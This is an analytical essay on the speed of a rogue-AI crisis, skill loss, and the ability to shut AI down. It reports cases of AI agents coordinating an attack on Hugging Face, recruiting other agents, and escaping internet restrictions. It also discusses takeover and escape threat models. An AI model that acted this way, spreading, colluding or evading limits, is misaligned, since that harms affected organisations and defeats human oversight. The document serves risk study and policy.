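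A computer program can spread much faster than people can react. In January 2003, a worm called Slammer copied itself between computers across the internet. David Moore and colleagues found that the number of infected machines at first doubled about every 8.5 seconds, and that the worm reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes.

Slammer was tiny, at 376 bytes, and ran on ordinary computers. A large AI model is very different. The minimum time to send a copy is:

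copying time in seconds = 8 × size in bytes ÷ connection speed in bits per second

A model that takes up one terabyte, or a trillion bytes of eight bits each, would take 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours, to copy over a connection that carries a billion bits a second. If every copy immediately began to send another, there would be 1,024 copies after ten rounds, which would take just over 22 hours.

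This calculation leaves out the hardest part, which is finding hardware to run each copy. If one copy needs eight specialised AI chips, 1,024 copies need 8,192. Most of these chips are in data centres, where they are expensive and usually busy, and the owners might notice unauthorised use. The agents would have to break into many data centres, rent chips with money they had obtained, or run smaller, less capable models. The supply of suitable machines could slow an AI's growth long before internet speed did.

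But an AI system may not need to copy itself. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents for its tests, and the attackers' numbers grew when other agents, already running on suitable chips at OpenAI's expense, found the message board and joined in. Within about three hours of the board's first message, 53 agents were using it. On 11 July, after one of them found a way to extract data from Hugging Face, the share of the board's active agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%.

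As organisations use more AI agents, more agents will already be running when a crisis begins. That makes recruiting them a more worrying route than copying, at least if many share the same model and can communicate. Recruitment could still fail, because agents with different developers or tasks might refuse to join or be too unreliable to cooperate for long.

### Physical limits

Sceptics of a sudden takeover can accept that software moves fast and still argue that physical production is slow. Lee's point about the factory applies to a misaligned AI too, since it would also have to wait months or years for construction. Chips, power stations and robots take time to make. If an AI needed its own industry before it could do without people, people would have years to notice and respond.

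The Hugging Face agents ran into smaller obstacles of this kind. Most of their actions failed. On 10 July some applied for access to private datasets and received no answer. Others had requests rejected because they appeared to come from bots. Hugging Face's reconstruction includes only 1,135 actions for that day, far fewer than for the next. Waiting for people can therefore slow an agent down, but this delay lasted less than a day because an agent then found a way in that needed nobody's approval.

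The argument that physical limits would slow a crisis is strong when an AI has to build something, but much weaker when it can cause harm by disrupting what people have already built. A water-treatment plant takes years to build, but its pumps can stop in seconds. If people have connected such equipment to a computer network, an AI could disrupt it without having to build anything first. People can reduce this danger by keeping essential controls off the network, but they have to decide to do this well before a crisis.

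People probably disagree about the speed of a crisis mainly because they are asking different questions. Those who expect a slow crisis usually ask how long an AI would take to replace human industry, which could well take years. Those who fear a fast one ask how long it would take to break or seize the parts of industry that people cannot live without, which could well take days. A misaligned AI that can plan would also have less to gain from a sudden disaster while it still relied on people to run its power stations, which makes a slower crisis somewhat more likely.

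### Three speeds of crisis

Gradual disempowerment would take years, leaving time even for an eleven-year medical training if people saw a reason to begin it. A crisis lasting weeks or months has received less attention, but it may be quite likely. The first attack might end within days, but finding every affected system could take much longer. OpenAI needed ten days to shut down the versions of one model family that it found on its own computers. If AI agents had entered thousands of organisations, each organisation would have to check its systems, replace credentials and rebuild machines, with only a limited number of specialists available to help. Services might fail repeatedly in the meantime. In a crisis of this length, people could learn parts of some jobs in time to help.

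A single crisis could also change speed, as the one in July 2026 did when twelve weeks of small incidents led to an intrusion that lasted under three days. The relearning times in the table are based on the controllers, pilots and wartime workers discussed in earlier sections. They apply only if instructors and equipment are available from the first day and someone has already decided to start retraining.

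| Time the decisive events take | What might happen | Best evidence | Relearning that could finish in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours to days | Agents spread through networks or disable essential services | One real intrusion with little lasting damage; RAND's fictional scenario | Short refreshers for people slightly out of practice, such as pilots who have missed a few months |
| Weeks to months | Agents remain in many systems, and services keep failing while people remove them | OpenAI's missed warnings and its ten-day shutdown; no example on a national scale | Narrow tasks for beginners in three to four months; lapsed controllers in four to six months |
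| Years | AI takes over economic and political work, or slowly builds the industry it needs to do without people | Theory and comparison with earlier technologies; no completed example | Most full training courses, if people decide early enough that they want the work back |

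## What happens when damage grows while people are still responding?

An air traffic controller whose qualification has lapsed and who requalifies in five months could be ready before a six-month crisis ends but too late to prevent most of the damage. How much damage a delay adds depends on how the damage grows. If it grows by the same amount each day, responding a week late adds a week's damage, but if it doubles every few days, as infections can early in an epidemic, one more week could make the total several times larger.

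A simple, illustrative model can show how much this matters. Its numbers for an AI crisis are invented because nobody has measured the real ones. But computer worms and epidemics have grown roughly as the model assumes, so research on them offers a check on it.

### How long damage takes to reach a limit

Let D be the damage, for instance the number of computers that hostile AI agents control. If it starts at D0 and doubles every T days, then after t days:

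D = D0 × 2^(t/T)

The critical lag is the time until D reaches the chosen limit, C, so solving for t gives:

critical lag = T × log₂(C/D0)

C/D0 is the headroom, or how many times larger the damage can become before it passes the limit. Its logarithm is the number of doublings that fit within that limit. A 1,000-fold headroom allows about ten doublings, so people have about 30 days to respond if damage doubles every 3 days, and about 600 days if it doubles every 60.

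Given how long relearning takes, the formula also shows how slowly damage would have to double for people to finish in time.

| Training | Time | Shortest workable doubling time, 1,000-fold headroom | The same, million-fold headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refresher for a pilot slightly out of practice | 2 weeks | 1.4 days | 0.7 days |
| Part of a lens grinder's trade | 4 months | 12 days | 6 days |
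| Lapsed air traffic controller | 6 months | 18 days | 9 days |
| A two-year course | 2 years | 73 days | 37 days |
| New air traffic controller | 3 years | 110 days | 55 days |
| Physician, at the longest | 11 years | 403 days | 201 days |

The real requirements are stricter, because relearning is only one part of the response lag.

Disagreement about how much damage a society could bear matters much less than disagreement about T, the time damage takes to double. A society that could bear ten times as much damage would reach its limit only 3.3 doublings later, or about ten days if damage doubles every 3 days. Doubling T doubles all the time available.

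### Skilled people who arrive a few at a time

The formula treats the response as a single event that stops all growth. In practice, some people could start work while others were still training, and each of them would slow the damage a little. A second model allows for this:

dD/dt = (g − kS)D

S = S0 + st

- g is the growth rate with no response. It equals ln 2 ÷ T, or about 0.23 a day if damage doubles every 3 days.
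- S is the number of skilled people at work, as a share of full staffing.
- S0 is the skill reserve, the share who can start work at once.
- s is the share who finish training and join them each day.
- k is the amount by which a full staff would cut the growth rate.

Damage grows as long as g is larger than kS, and peaks when the two are equal, after (g − kS0)/(ks) days. Until then the growth rate falls in a straight line from g − kS0 to zero, so on average it is half its starting value. Multiplying that average by the time to the peak gives the total growth:

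ln(Dpeak/D0) = (g − kS0)² ÷ (2ks)

Suppose that damage doubles every 3 days and that k = 2g, so a full staff would halve the damage every 3 days. Suppose also that training adds 1/180 of a full staff each day. A country with no reserve would be fully staffed after 180 days, and its damage would peak after 90 days at 32,768 times its starting level, or 15 doublings. If a quarter of the staff were ready at the start and training went at the same pace, damage would peak after 45 days at about 13 times its starting level.

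The reserve has such a large effect because the formula squares the initial growth rate. A quarter of the staff can halve that rate, which cuts the number of doublings to a quarter, from 15 to 3.75. To match this without a reserve, the country would have to train people four times as fast. Training them twice as fast would leave 7.5 doublings, or about 180-fold growth.

These results overstate how much training helps, because they assume the first trainees are useful from the first day. The next table adds a version in which nobody finishes training for 30 days.

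| Staff ready at the start | Peak damage if trainees arrive from day 1 | Peak damage if trainees arrive from day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 33,000 times the starting level | About 34 million times |
| A quarter | About 13 times | About 430 times |
| Half | No growth | No growth |

With half the staff ready, kS0 equals g, so damage cannot grow, however long the trainees take. A reserve that large would give people time to relearn everything else, but keeping those staff in practice would cost money every year.

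A smaller reserve also has to provide the teachers. If half of the quarter-sized reserve spent the crisis teaching and the pace of training stayed the same, damage would peak at nearly 350 times the starting level instead of 13, even with trainees arriving from day 1. The peak also depends on the pace of training. If the country with a quarter-sized reserve still took 180 days to fill its remaining posts, damage would peak at 32 times the starting level.

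In this model, damage falls after the peak. That makes sense for hijacked computers, which people can clean, but not for deaths, which are permanent.

### Staff shortages during the Ebola epidemic

The 2014 Ebola epidemic in West Africa resembled the second model, because cases were multiplying while health services were still finding and training staff. *Ebola in West Africa* (Frieden and Damon, 2015) describes the response of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), where both authors worked. In a CDC model, each month's delay in expanding the response roughly tripled the number of cases at the peak. If that increase came only from another month of growth, cases would have been doubling about every 19 days. The model also showed that the epidemic would decline if health workers isolated about 70% of patients effectively and buried the dead safely.

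Frieden and Damon list a shortage of trained staff, and the inability to add staff fast enough, among the main obstacles in the worst-affected countries. Nigeria was in a better position when a traveller brought the disease there in July. In the first week after the diagnosis, 13 people from its field epidemiology training programme joined the response. Another 40 doctors from the programme followed within about two weeks, and Nigeria's polio programme supplied leaders and staff. They oversaw the training of 2,300 health workers and set up a treatment unit in 14 days. Nigeria had 19 further cases before the outbreak ended.

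Nigeria's experience suggests that a small group of experts can do a lot if they start early, partly by teaching others. But Nigeria's outbreak also began with a single traveller, while the disease had spread widely in Liberia and Sierra Leone before substantial help arrived. In the model's terms, Nigeria had both a larger S0 and a smaller D0, and we can't tell from the comparison how much each contributed.

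### How quickly people would have had to stop a worm

Computer worms allow a more exact test of the critical-lag formula. The Code-Red worm infected almost 360,000 computers in fourteen hours on 19 July 2001. In *Internet Quarantine* (2003), Moore, Shannon and colleagues used simulations to find how quickly defenders would need to react to contain Code-Red or a faster worm. Their reaction time covers detecting the worm, telling every defender and switching on the defence, so it is close to response lag as used here.

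In the simulations, each infected computer contacts 10 random internet addresses a second. There are about 4.3 billion addresses, and 360,000 of them belong to vulnerable computers, so an infected computer infects another about every 20 minutes at first. At that rate, the number of infected computers doubles every 13.8 minutes.

The best defence they tested was content filtering, which recognises the worm's code and blocks it everywhere at once. The table compares the reaction times from their simulations with the critical-lag formula, assuming the worm starts on one computer.

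| Worm's speed | Limit on infected computers | Critical lag by the formula | Reaction time needed in the simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 contacts a second | 1% | 2.7 hours | 2 hours |
| 100 contacts a second | 10% | 21 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 1,000 contacts a second | 10% | 2.1 minutes | 2 minutes |

The formula's estimate is close, but it allows slightly too much time. One reason is that Moore and colleagues wanted a defence that would work in 95% of outbreaks, including those in which the worm finds victims unusually fast by chance. Their worm may also have started on more than one computer. A response planned for an average crisis would be too slow in a good share of real ones.

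Another defence was to block each infected computer individually. To hold Code-Red to 1%, defenders would have had to react within 20 minutes instead of 2 hours. An infected computer takes 20 minutes to find its first new victim, so if defenders react more slowly, it infects another computer before they block it. More headroom doesn't solve this problem, because given unlimited time the worm would eventually reach every vulnerable computer.

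The same difference could matter in an AI crisis. If engineers can find one change that shuts out hostile agents everywhere, they can use the whole critical lag to find it. If each organisation has to remove the agents itself, people must clear an average system faster than the agents on it can take over another. That would require many more skilled people working at the same time.

A very fast response can still fail if it has gaps. When only the 100 largest internet networks filtered the worm, they covered over 98% of the routes between vulnerable computers. But a worm making 100 contacts a second infected at least 18% of those computers, even when the networks reacted in less than a second.

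People could not have repaired computers fast enough to contain any of these worms. Moore and colleagues note that developing and testing a security update usually took days, and that most computers infected by Code-Red remained vulnerable for sixteen days. They concluded that the first response had to be automatic. In a crisis this fast, even experts in full practice would respond only after the worm had spread, so how fast novices learn would not affect containment. It could still affect how quickly people restored services afterwards.

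### What a week cost during the COVID-19 pandemic

Epidemics take days to double, longer than worms, so a delay of a week or two is more relevant. Pei, Kandula and Shaman (2020), in *Differential effects of intervention timing on COVID-19 spread in the United States*, estimated what would have happened if Americans had adopted social distancing and other measures one or two weeks earlier. They fitted a model to reported cases, deaths and people's movements, then reran it with the earlier dates. Columbia University Mailman School of Public Health's *COVID-19 Projections* gives the results up to 3 May 2020.

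| Measures adopted | US cases avoided | US deaths avoided | New York area cases avoided | New York area deaths avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One week earlier | 53% | 49% | 73% | 78% |
| Two weeks earlier | 91% | 91% | 97% | 97% |

For the whole country, acting one week earlier would have prevented about 32,000 deaths, and two weeks earlier about 59,000.

If cases doubled at a constant rate, each week of earlier action would divide total cases by the same number. In the New York area, acting one week earlier leaves 27% of cases, so acting two weeks earlier should leave 27% of 27%, or about 7%, but the simulation gives 3%. For the whole country, the same calculation gives 22% and the simulation gives 9%. Constant doubling is therefore only a rough approximation, presumably because the virus did not spread at a steady rate that March, and here it underestimates the benefit of acting two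 weeks earlier.

This test is weaker than it may appear because Pei and colleagues also used a model in which infections multiply, which makes some agreement inevitable. They acknowledge that uncertainty, economic worries and the decision-making process would have made earlier action difficult. Johns Hopkins' *Differential Effects of Intervention Timing on COVID-19 Spread in the United States*, a review of the preprint, adds that Pei and colleagues treated many different measures as one and that their results apply mainly to densely populated areas.

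Estimates for other countries agree that delay did a lot of harm but differ on how much. The review *Transmission dynamics model and the coronavirus disease 2019 epidemic* cites a model for China that estimated 40,991 cases if measures had come five days earlier and 351,874 if they had come five days later. That ten-day difference multiplies cases by almost nine, which implies that they doubled about every three days.

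The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) reports an estimate that locking down a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England's first wave, or 48% of them according to the BMA's *23,000 COVID deaths could have been avoided with earlier lockdown, inquiry finds*. *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* estimates that about 34,000 deaths would have been prevented if both voluntary distancing and lockdown had started a week earlier. It also estimates that the country could have left full lockdown after 35 days instead of 69. People who respond late therefore suffer more damage and have more to repair, which in an AI crisis would keep scarce experts busy for longer.

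### If growth doesn't stay exponential

Nothing can keep doubling forever, because a worm eventually runs out of vulnerable computers and an epidemic runs out of people it can infect. If hostile agents start with one computer and can reach only a million, the 34-million-fold increase in the table is impossible.

Moore and colleagues account for saturation by multiplying the growth rate by the share of computers not yet infected. When a worm has infected 10% of its targets, each infected computer still spreads it at 90% of the original rate, so the simple formula remains accurate for any limit well below the maximum. Saturation helps only if the maximum is bearable. If damage stops growing because hostile agents already control every vulnerable power station, people have missed their chance to contain it.

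Growth may also stop being exponential much earlier, which would be a more serious problem for the model. *A Three-Scale Network Model for the Early Growth Dynamics*, a paper on the West African Ebola epidemic, predicts that an outbreak from a single starting point grows exponentially for a while and then by a steady amount. If damage grew by its starting amount every 3 days instead of doubling, a 1,000-fold headroom would last more than eight years, long enough for most of the training in the first table. But the Ebola model reproduces Liberia's continued exponential growth when it includes three independent outbreaks, and software can also start spreading from many places at once.

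Growth could speed up as well. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, model a group of AI agents that break into computers to run more agents, while defenders or expiring resources remove some of them:

τ × dN/dt = N × (κp(N) − μ)

A group of N agents tries to add more, and each attempt takes time τ. An attempt succeeds with probability p(N), and a success adds κ agents for each existing one. The group loses a share μ of its agents during each attempt. When agents cooperate, p rises with N, so a small group loses more agents than it adds, while a large enough group grows. In one example with invented values, a group of 16 agents dies out, but a group larger than about 463 keeps growing.

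If this is right, people could stop such a group by reducing it below the critical size, without removing every agent. That is encouraging for a small reserve of experts who can act immediately. But above that size, the group doubles faster as it grows, until the doubling time approaches a minimum. People who measured T early would overestimate how long they had.

### If people adapt before the official response

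In both models, growth slows only when the planned response arrives. Real people react sooner, in ways that don't require much training. During an epidemic they stay at home or avoid crowds, and during an AI crisis they might unplug equipment or stop trusting certain messages.

*Inferring UK COVID‐19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data* (Wood, 2021) used death records to estimate when people had caught the virus, and found that fatal infections were probably falling before the full UK lockdown. *Was R < 1 before the English lockdowns?* questions whether another model's estimates of the effect of lockdown timing are statistically valid. If people had already reversed the epidemic's growth, an earlier lockdown would have saved fewer lives than those estimates suggest. This is compatible with the Inquiry's finding that earlier restrictions might have made the mandatory lockdown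 shorter or unnecessary.

Something similar may have happened in Sierra Leone. *Evaluation of the Benefits and Risks of Introducing Ebola Community Care Centers* forecast that 500 extra treatment beds in the country's Western Area in mid-December 2014 would slow the epidemic but not reverse it. In *Temporal Changes in Ebola Transmission in Sierra Leone*, Camacho, Kucharski and colleagues (2015) used data up to January to estimate that the average patient there infected fewer than one other person from early December. Most of the districts they studied had too few beds from August to December, and supply caught up with need only as transmission fell. More beds probably helped, but people may also have changed their behaviour and burial practices, and Camacho and colleagues could not separate the effects.

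Adaptation supports the reversibility argument but also changes it. If simple precautions can make the damage shrink, people don't need to rush to relearn their skills, which then matter for recovery rather than for stopping the crisis. If precautions only slow the growth, they lengthen T and give training a better chance, but acting early still prevents more damage than acting late.

### If damage comes in jumps

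Some damage grows suddenly. A power grid may run normally until several parts fail together, and a water company that loses its control system loses it for the whole city at once. The July 2026 intrusion also grew suddenly on 11 July, when most of the active agents on the message board joined the attack.

The critical-lag formula doesn't apply to such cases, because an early T wouldn't help predict when the next jump would come. There is still a critical lag, which is the time until the first jump that takes damage past the limit, and it could be an hour or a year. People who can immediately work without AI would be useful in either case, while trainees would help only if the jump came late.

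Damage that grows in jumps can also help people respond. If a damaged system stays stable for months between failures, people can train in the meantime, perhaps without the damage growing at all. They would still need to know roughly how long the lull would last before relying on a long training course.

### What nobody has measured

The largest weakness in applying any of this to AI is that the doubling time is unknown. Crawley and Tanaka call their work a toy theory and say it doesn't establish whether any existing group of agents is near the critical size. They point out that OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, but its published results on how groups of agents perform in cybersecurity tasks cover groups of at most 16.

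A single crisis would probably also have several doubling times. The number of hijacked computers might double in hours, while food shortages might take weeks to spread and a loss of political influence might take years. Someone who needs six months to relearn hospital work would be too late for the hijacked computers but might be in time for the food shortages.

The required doubling times in the first table can be calculated without knowing how fast damage would actually double. With a 1,000-fold headroom and smooth exponential growth, relying on six months of retraining means assuming that damage would double no faster than about every 18 days. Crawley and Tanaka propose testing gradually larger groups of agents in controlled environments to measure how their abilities grow with their numbers and how quickly defenders remove them. Such tests could give a rough doubling time for hijacked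 computers, though not for the shortages of food, power or medical care that might follow.

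## Does switching AI off require relearning, or only living with lower output for a time?

If people could switch off a dangerous AI system within hours, the speed at which the damage had been doubling would hardly matter. The damage would stop growing, and people could then relearn the system's work at whatever speed training allows. This is probably the best reply a defender of the reversibility argument can make, because they can accept that relearning is slow and still deny that the delay is dangerous.

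Stopping an AI system is much easier than replacing it. It takes technicians who can cut the power or revoke the system's access, and someone with the authority to tell them to. If they are still in practice, they can act without relearning anything, so on this view lost skills delay only the recovery afterward. OpenAI's staff did not have to learn anything new before they began shutting down their tests in July 2026.

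Sienicki and Sienicki agree that switching AI off is practical and effective in many settings. But they point out that it works only if people notice the danger in time, can reach the machines involved, and can stop them without creating a worse hazard. Detection has already proved slow. The other two conditions depend on where the AI is running and how heavily people rely on it.

### When stopping costs too much

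An organisation can have the legal right to switch a system off and physical access to the machines, but no workable way to carry on without it. Sienicki and Sienicki expect this to put strong pressure on people to keep the system running.

A simple calculation shows how the pressure works. Suppose a rogue system would do harm H if it kept running, switching it off would do harm S, and a shutdown would prevent all of H. If officials think there is a probability p that the system is dangerous, they should switch it off when:

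p > S/H

Lost skills can still delay a shutdown by making it more harmful. If a shutdown would do 1% as much harm as the rogue system, officials should act on a suspicion of just over 1 in 100. If people rely on the system so heavily that a shutdown would do half as much harm as the rogue system, officials should wait until they think it more likely than not that the system is dangerous. That wait would be reasonable, but the damage would grow while they gathered evidence, and a misaligned AI might choose to act when people relied on it most.

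*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) describes the extreme case, in which an AI that runs a fully automated economy stops working, perhaps because it has modified itself to receive unlimited reward without doing anything useful. By then it has replaced the machines people understood with robotic factories and specialised computers that people can't operate or maintain. People would have to rebuild with their own labour, possibly from a primitive level of technology and amid widespread violence. The paper leaves open whether this would threaten humanity's survival.

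They also note that if the same AI stopped as soon as it took over, before causing any harm, the outcome would be the same as if it had never taken over. The danger in their scenario comes from what people have handed over by the time the AI stops. But they assume total dependence and do not estimate how long rebuilding would take, so we can learn little from the scenario about a society that has delegated only part of its work. They do argue that competition pushes firms to remove slow human decisions, which is a reason to expect dependence to grow. They also expect an AI that had taken over to prevent people from switching it off, so they would reject the sceptic's reply even before considering the consequences of switching it off.

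### What people can do without

Whether a country can withstand an AI shutdown depends mainly on the services that keep people alive, so the fall in total output is a poor measure of the danger. Losing 2% of output could be more dangerous than losing half if the 2% included water treatment and the larger loss left essential services running.

It isn't always obvious which services are essential. Card payments, for example, are essential if shops cannot sell food without them. The longer a shutdown lasts, the more work becomes essential. Routine pump maintenance can wait a week, but after six months without it the pumps begin to fail. A list of essential services that officials drew up for a weekend outage would therefore be too short for a year without AI.

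### How long supplies would last

Suppose a country has stores that could meet its whole need for something for B days. Fallback operation, which means running the service without its usual automation, meets a share f of that need each day. People take the remaining 1 − f from the stores, so:

days until supplies run out = B ÷ (1 − f)

With stores that would last 30 days on their own and a fallback that meets 80% of need, supplies last 150 days. If the fallback meets 95%, they last 600 days. Relearning is urgent only if supplies would run out before people finished it.

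The share f refers to what people need, which may be much less than they normally use. If a water company can supply only 60% of its normal output by hand, but people need only 50% of that normal output for drinking, cooking and hygiene, then manual operation meets the whole need and can continue indefinitely. So the urgency of relearning can depend as much on how well people ration as on how fast they learn.

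The table applies the test to an invented town that has switched off its AI.

| Service | Stores | Share of need met by fallback | Supplies last | Relearning time | Is relearning urgent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity for essential uses | None | 100% | No limit | 2 years | No |
| Food distribution | 30 days | 80% | 150 days | 60 days | No |
| Medicines | 60 days | 50% | 120 days | 180 days | Yes |
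| Drinking water | 2 days | 95% | 40 days | 120 days | Yes |

Running the grid takes the longest to relearn, but relearning it isn't urgent, because the few people who can still do it by hand produce enough electricity for essential uses. The town's main problem is drinking water. Its fallback supplies nearly all the water it needs, but it can store very little to cover the rest. If the electricity fallback met only 99% of essential need, the shortage would begin at once, because the town has no stored power. The water pumps might then fail too.

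By the same test, a fallback must meet at least 1 − B/R of need to cover R days of relearning with B days of stores. With 30 days of stores, a job that takes six months to relearn requires a fallback that meets about 83% of need, and one that takes three years requires about 97%. A two-week refresher requires no fallback, because the stores would outlast it.

The basic formula is pessimistic partly because it treats f as fixed, while trainees would gradually add to output. If output rose steadily from 80% of need to 100% while people relearned, the average shortfall would be half as large, and 30 days of stores would cover 300 days of relearning instead of 150. Rationing can help just as much. If the country in the first example cut its need by 10%, its daily shortfall would fall from 20% of the original need to 10%, and its stores would again last 300 days.

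But f could also fall. Staff working by hand get tired, and equipment wears out. When the fallback is nearly sufficient, a small error in estimating f has a large effect. A country that expects 95% and gets 90% has 300 days instead of 600. National averages can mislead, since a month's food in one region doesn't feed people in another if the lorries have stopped. A country that had never tried to run a service without AI would be guessing at f, and the sceptic's claim that people could simply live with less depends on that guess.

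### Three computer failures

AI has not yet become essential enough for anyone to test this directly. The closest evidence comes from cyberattacks that suddenly left a power grid, a shipping company and a health service without the computers that ran them.

On 23 December 2015, attackers took remote control of three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies and cut off about 225,000 customers. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (Robert Lee, Michael Assante and Tim Conway, 2016) explains that the companies restored power by sending staff to substations to operate the equipment by hand. Kim Zetter (2016) reported in Wired that the power was back within one to six hours, but the control centres were not fully working more than two months later. She added that many American grid control systems had no manual backup, so the same attack might have caused a longer blackout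 there.

Maersk, the Danish shipping company, lost most of its computers to the NotPetya malware on 27 June 2017. Its chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, said the following January that staff had rebuilt the network in ten days, reinstalling 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs, and had meanwhile handled cargo by hand with only a 20% drop in volume. Maersk put its losses at $250 million to $300 million. Its recovery involved luck. In *The Untold Story of NotPetya* (2018), Andy Greenberg reports that the only surviving copy of data needed to rebuild the network was in Ghana, where a power cut had disconnected a server before the malware reached it.

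The Irish case is the closest to a deliberate shutdown. When ransomware, which scrambles files until the victim pays, hit Ireland's Health Service Executive on 14 May 2021, managers switched off all its computer systems within hours to stop the ransomware spreading. Doctors and nurses went back to pen and paper, and hospitals cancelled many appointments. *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), PwC's review for the health service, reports that the attackers released the decryption key six days later, but that staff did not restore 99% of applications until 21 September. It concludes that recovery would probably have taken considerably longer without the key.

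| Case | Fallback | Time to restore service | Time to restore computers | Main loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian grid, 2015 | Staff operated substations by hand | 1 to 6 hours | More than 2 months | About 225,000 customers without power |
| Maersk, 2017 | Staff booked and moved cargo by hand | About 80% of volume continued | 10 days for the main rebuild | $250 million to $300 million |
| Irish health service, 2021 | Staff used paper records | Partial service throughout | About 4 months | Cancelled care; about €80 million in costs by late 2022 |

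These cases support the sceptic in two ways. All three organisations kept going or recovered quickly without their usual computers, long before repairing them. The Irish managers were also willing to switch off nearly everything on the first morning, despite serious harm to patients, because they judged that leaving the systems on would be worse.

But the trained staff were still there. Ukrainian engineers knew how to operate a substation, Maersk's staff knew where containers had to go, and Irish doctors could examine a patient without a computer. They had lost their records and tools but not their judgement, so relearning took little or no time. If a hospital had delegated diagnosis to AI for twenty years, an outage would leave it without that judgement too. The outages show the value of a good fallback, but not that one would exist after long delegation.

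### Suspensions and pauses in 2026

AI companies have also shown that they can suspend models and pause training. In 2026 the suspension of Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, lasted 18 days. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that the company had kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold until 28 August. After an agent in training got round restrictions on its internet access in September, OpenAI paused further training and testing of its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that the company would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

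Both companies stopped despite competitive pressure to carry on, which is encouraging and weakens the claim that commercial pressure makes every stop impossible. But hardly anyone's life depended on what they stopped. Customers who lost Fable 5 could use another company's model or go back to doing the work themselves, as most had a few years earlier. OpenAI's pauses mainly delayed its own research. In terms of the test, the fallback met almost all of people's essential needs, so the stops could have lasted much longer without making relearning urgent.

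The same stops would be harder if hospitals and water companies relied on one model and had no staff who could work without it. A service with two days of stores and a fallback that met 75% of need would last eight days, less than half of an 18-day suspension. Stopping does little harm today because dependence is low, so the companies' willingness to stop now is weak evidence of what they would do if dependence were high.

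### Copies outside known data centres

So far, switching off has meant disconnecting machines in known locations. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, consider this relatively straightforward if the AI runs only in data centres. Shutting down an AI that has spread widely to personal computers would be much harder, and they are unsure whether it is technically possible. People would have to find every copy, for instance by tracing internet addresses, and finding them all could be very difficult or effectively impossible.

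Vermeer's RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025) examines what the United States could try if an AI had spread around the world and threatened humanity. He chose options that might work globally, at short notice and without other countries' help. He left out local measures such as cutting power to data centres, though he thinks these would probably be better whenever people know where the targets are.

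Vermeer's most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth to damage electronics on the ground with the electromagnetic pulse. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the mainland United States would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Ordinary buildings would shield many of the computers inside, especially in large data centres, but the pulse could badly damage the power grid. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate. Vermeer concludes that the option may not be viable.

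Shutting down the internet would be less violent but also unreliable. One method is to stop the largest network companies from announcing where traffic should go, but many of these companies are outside the United States. Another is to disable the root servers of the domain name system, which turns website names into numerical addresses. Nine of the twelve organisations that run these servers have headquarters in the United States, so this might be easier to arrange. Most name lookups would fail after about a day. But the system exists mainly for people's convenience, and a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly.

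Physically cutting connections would be slower still. The internet has more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks pass traffic to one another, and over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchanges and some key groups of cables might disrupt most traffic, but the rest could take other routes. None of these methods would remove the AI from the machines it had already reached. People would still have to do that, without the internet to coordinate the work.

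Vermeer's third option is to release specialised AI tools, either to use up the computing power the rogue AI needs or to hunt down its copies. This would do less collateral damage if it worked, but nobody has built a tool for this purpose, and people might lose control of it too. He concludes that existing methods are unlikely to be reliable against an AI that has spread globally, and that governments should concentrate on prevention and on planning together in advance.

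These options weaken the sceptic's distinction between stopping the AI and recovering afterwards. Cutting power to one data centre removes the AI and leaves everything else working. Shutting down the internet or damaging the grid also disables payments, communications and industrial controls that may never have used AI. The fallback share f would drop in many services at once, and people would have to relearn far more than the work they had delegated. A country that knows where its AI is running can therefore tolerate a greater loss of skills than one that would have to switch off almost everything.

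### Building an off switch in advance

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett and his co-authors work, wants governments to prepare a more precise way of stopping AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) defines an "Off Switch" as the technical, legal and institutional arrangements that would let the world halt dangerous AI development and use on demand. MIRI believes the current course of AI development is likely to lead to human extinction, and it favours an eventual international halt. People who reject that forecast could still want the ability to stop AI as a precaution.

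Barnett and colleagues rate how close the necessary measures are to being usable. They see no technological obstacle to tracking shipments of AI chips, inspecting data centres or restricting what data centres do. They give their lowest rating to chips that report their own location, software controls on AI computing, and monitoring of personal computers. They call these ratings preliminary. If the ratings are roughly right, governments could soon build a good off switch for known data centres but would have few ways to stop copies of an AI running elsewhere. Countries would also have to cooperate for years before the crisis to build the switch.

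A narrower bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), is before the U.S. House of Representatives. It would require the largest AI companies to be able to shut down their most powerful systems. They would also have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users, or suspend particular accounts. The bill would initially cover companies that earn at least $500 million a year from an AI system that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop.

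After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to use these powers. An incident would qualify if an AI system's unintended behaviour killed at least 10 people or did at least $100 million of economic damage. Even without such harm, sabotage of a shutdown instruction would qualify, as would an AI system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. Ignoring an order could cost it up to $20 million a day, which is far more than the smallest covered company's daily revenue but only about 15% of the daily revenue of a company that takes in $50 billion a year.

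The bill would give companies 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it, which is longer than some acute crises would last. Its definition of an incident also excludes events during structured testing. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that lawmakers cited the attack on Hugging Face in support of the bill, but that attack grew out of a test. A court might decide that the attack was no longer part of the test once the agents broke into another company, though the wording is open to dispute. A developer also couldn't easily switch off a stolen copy of its model, or one that somebody else had downloaded and was running.

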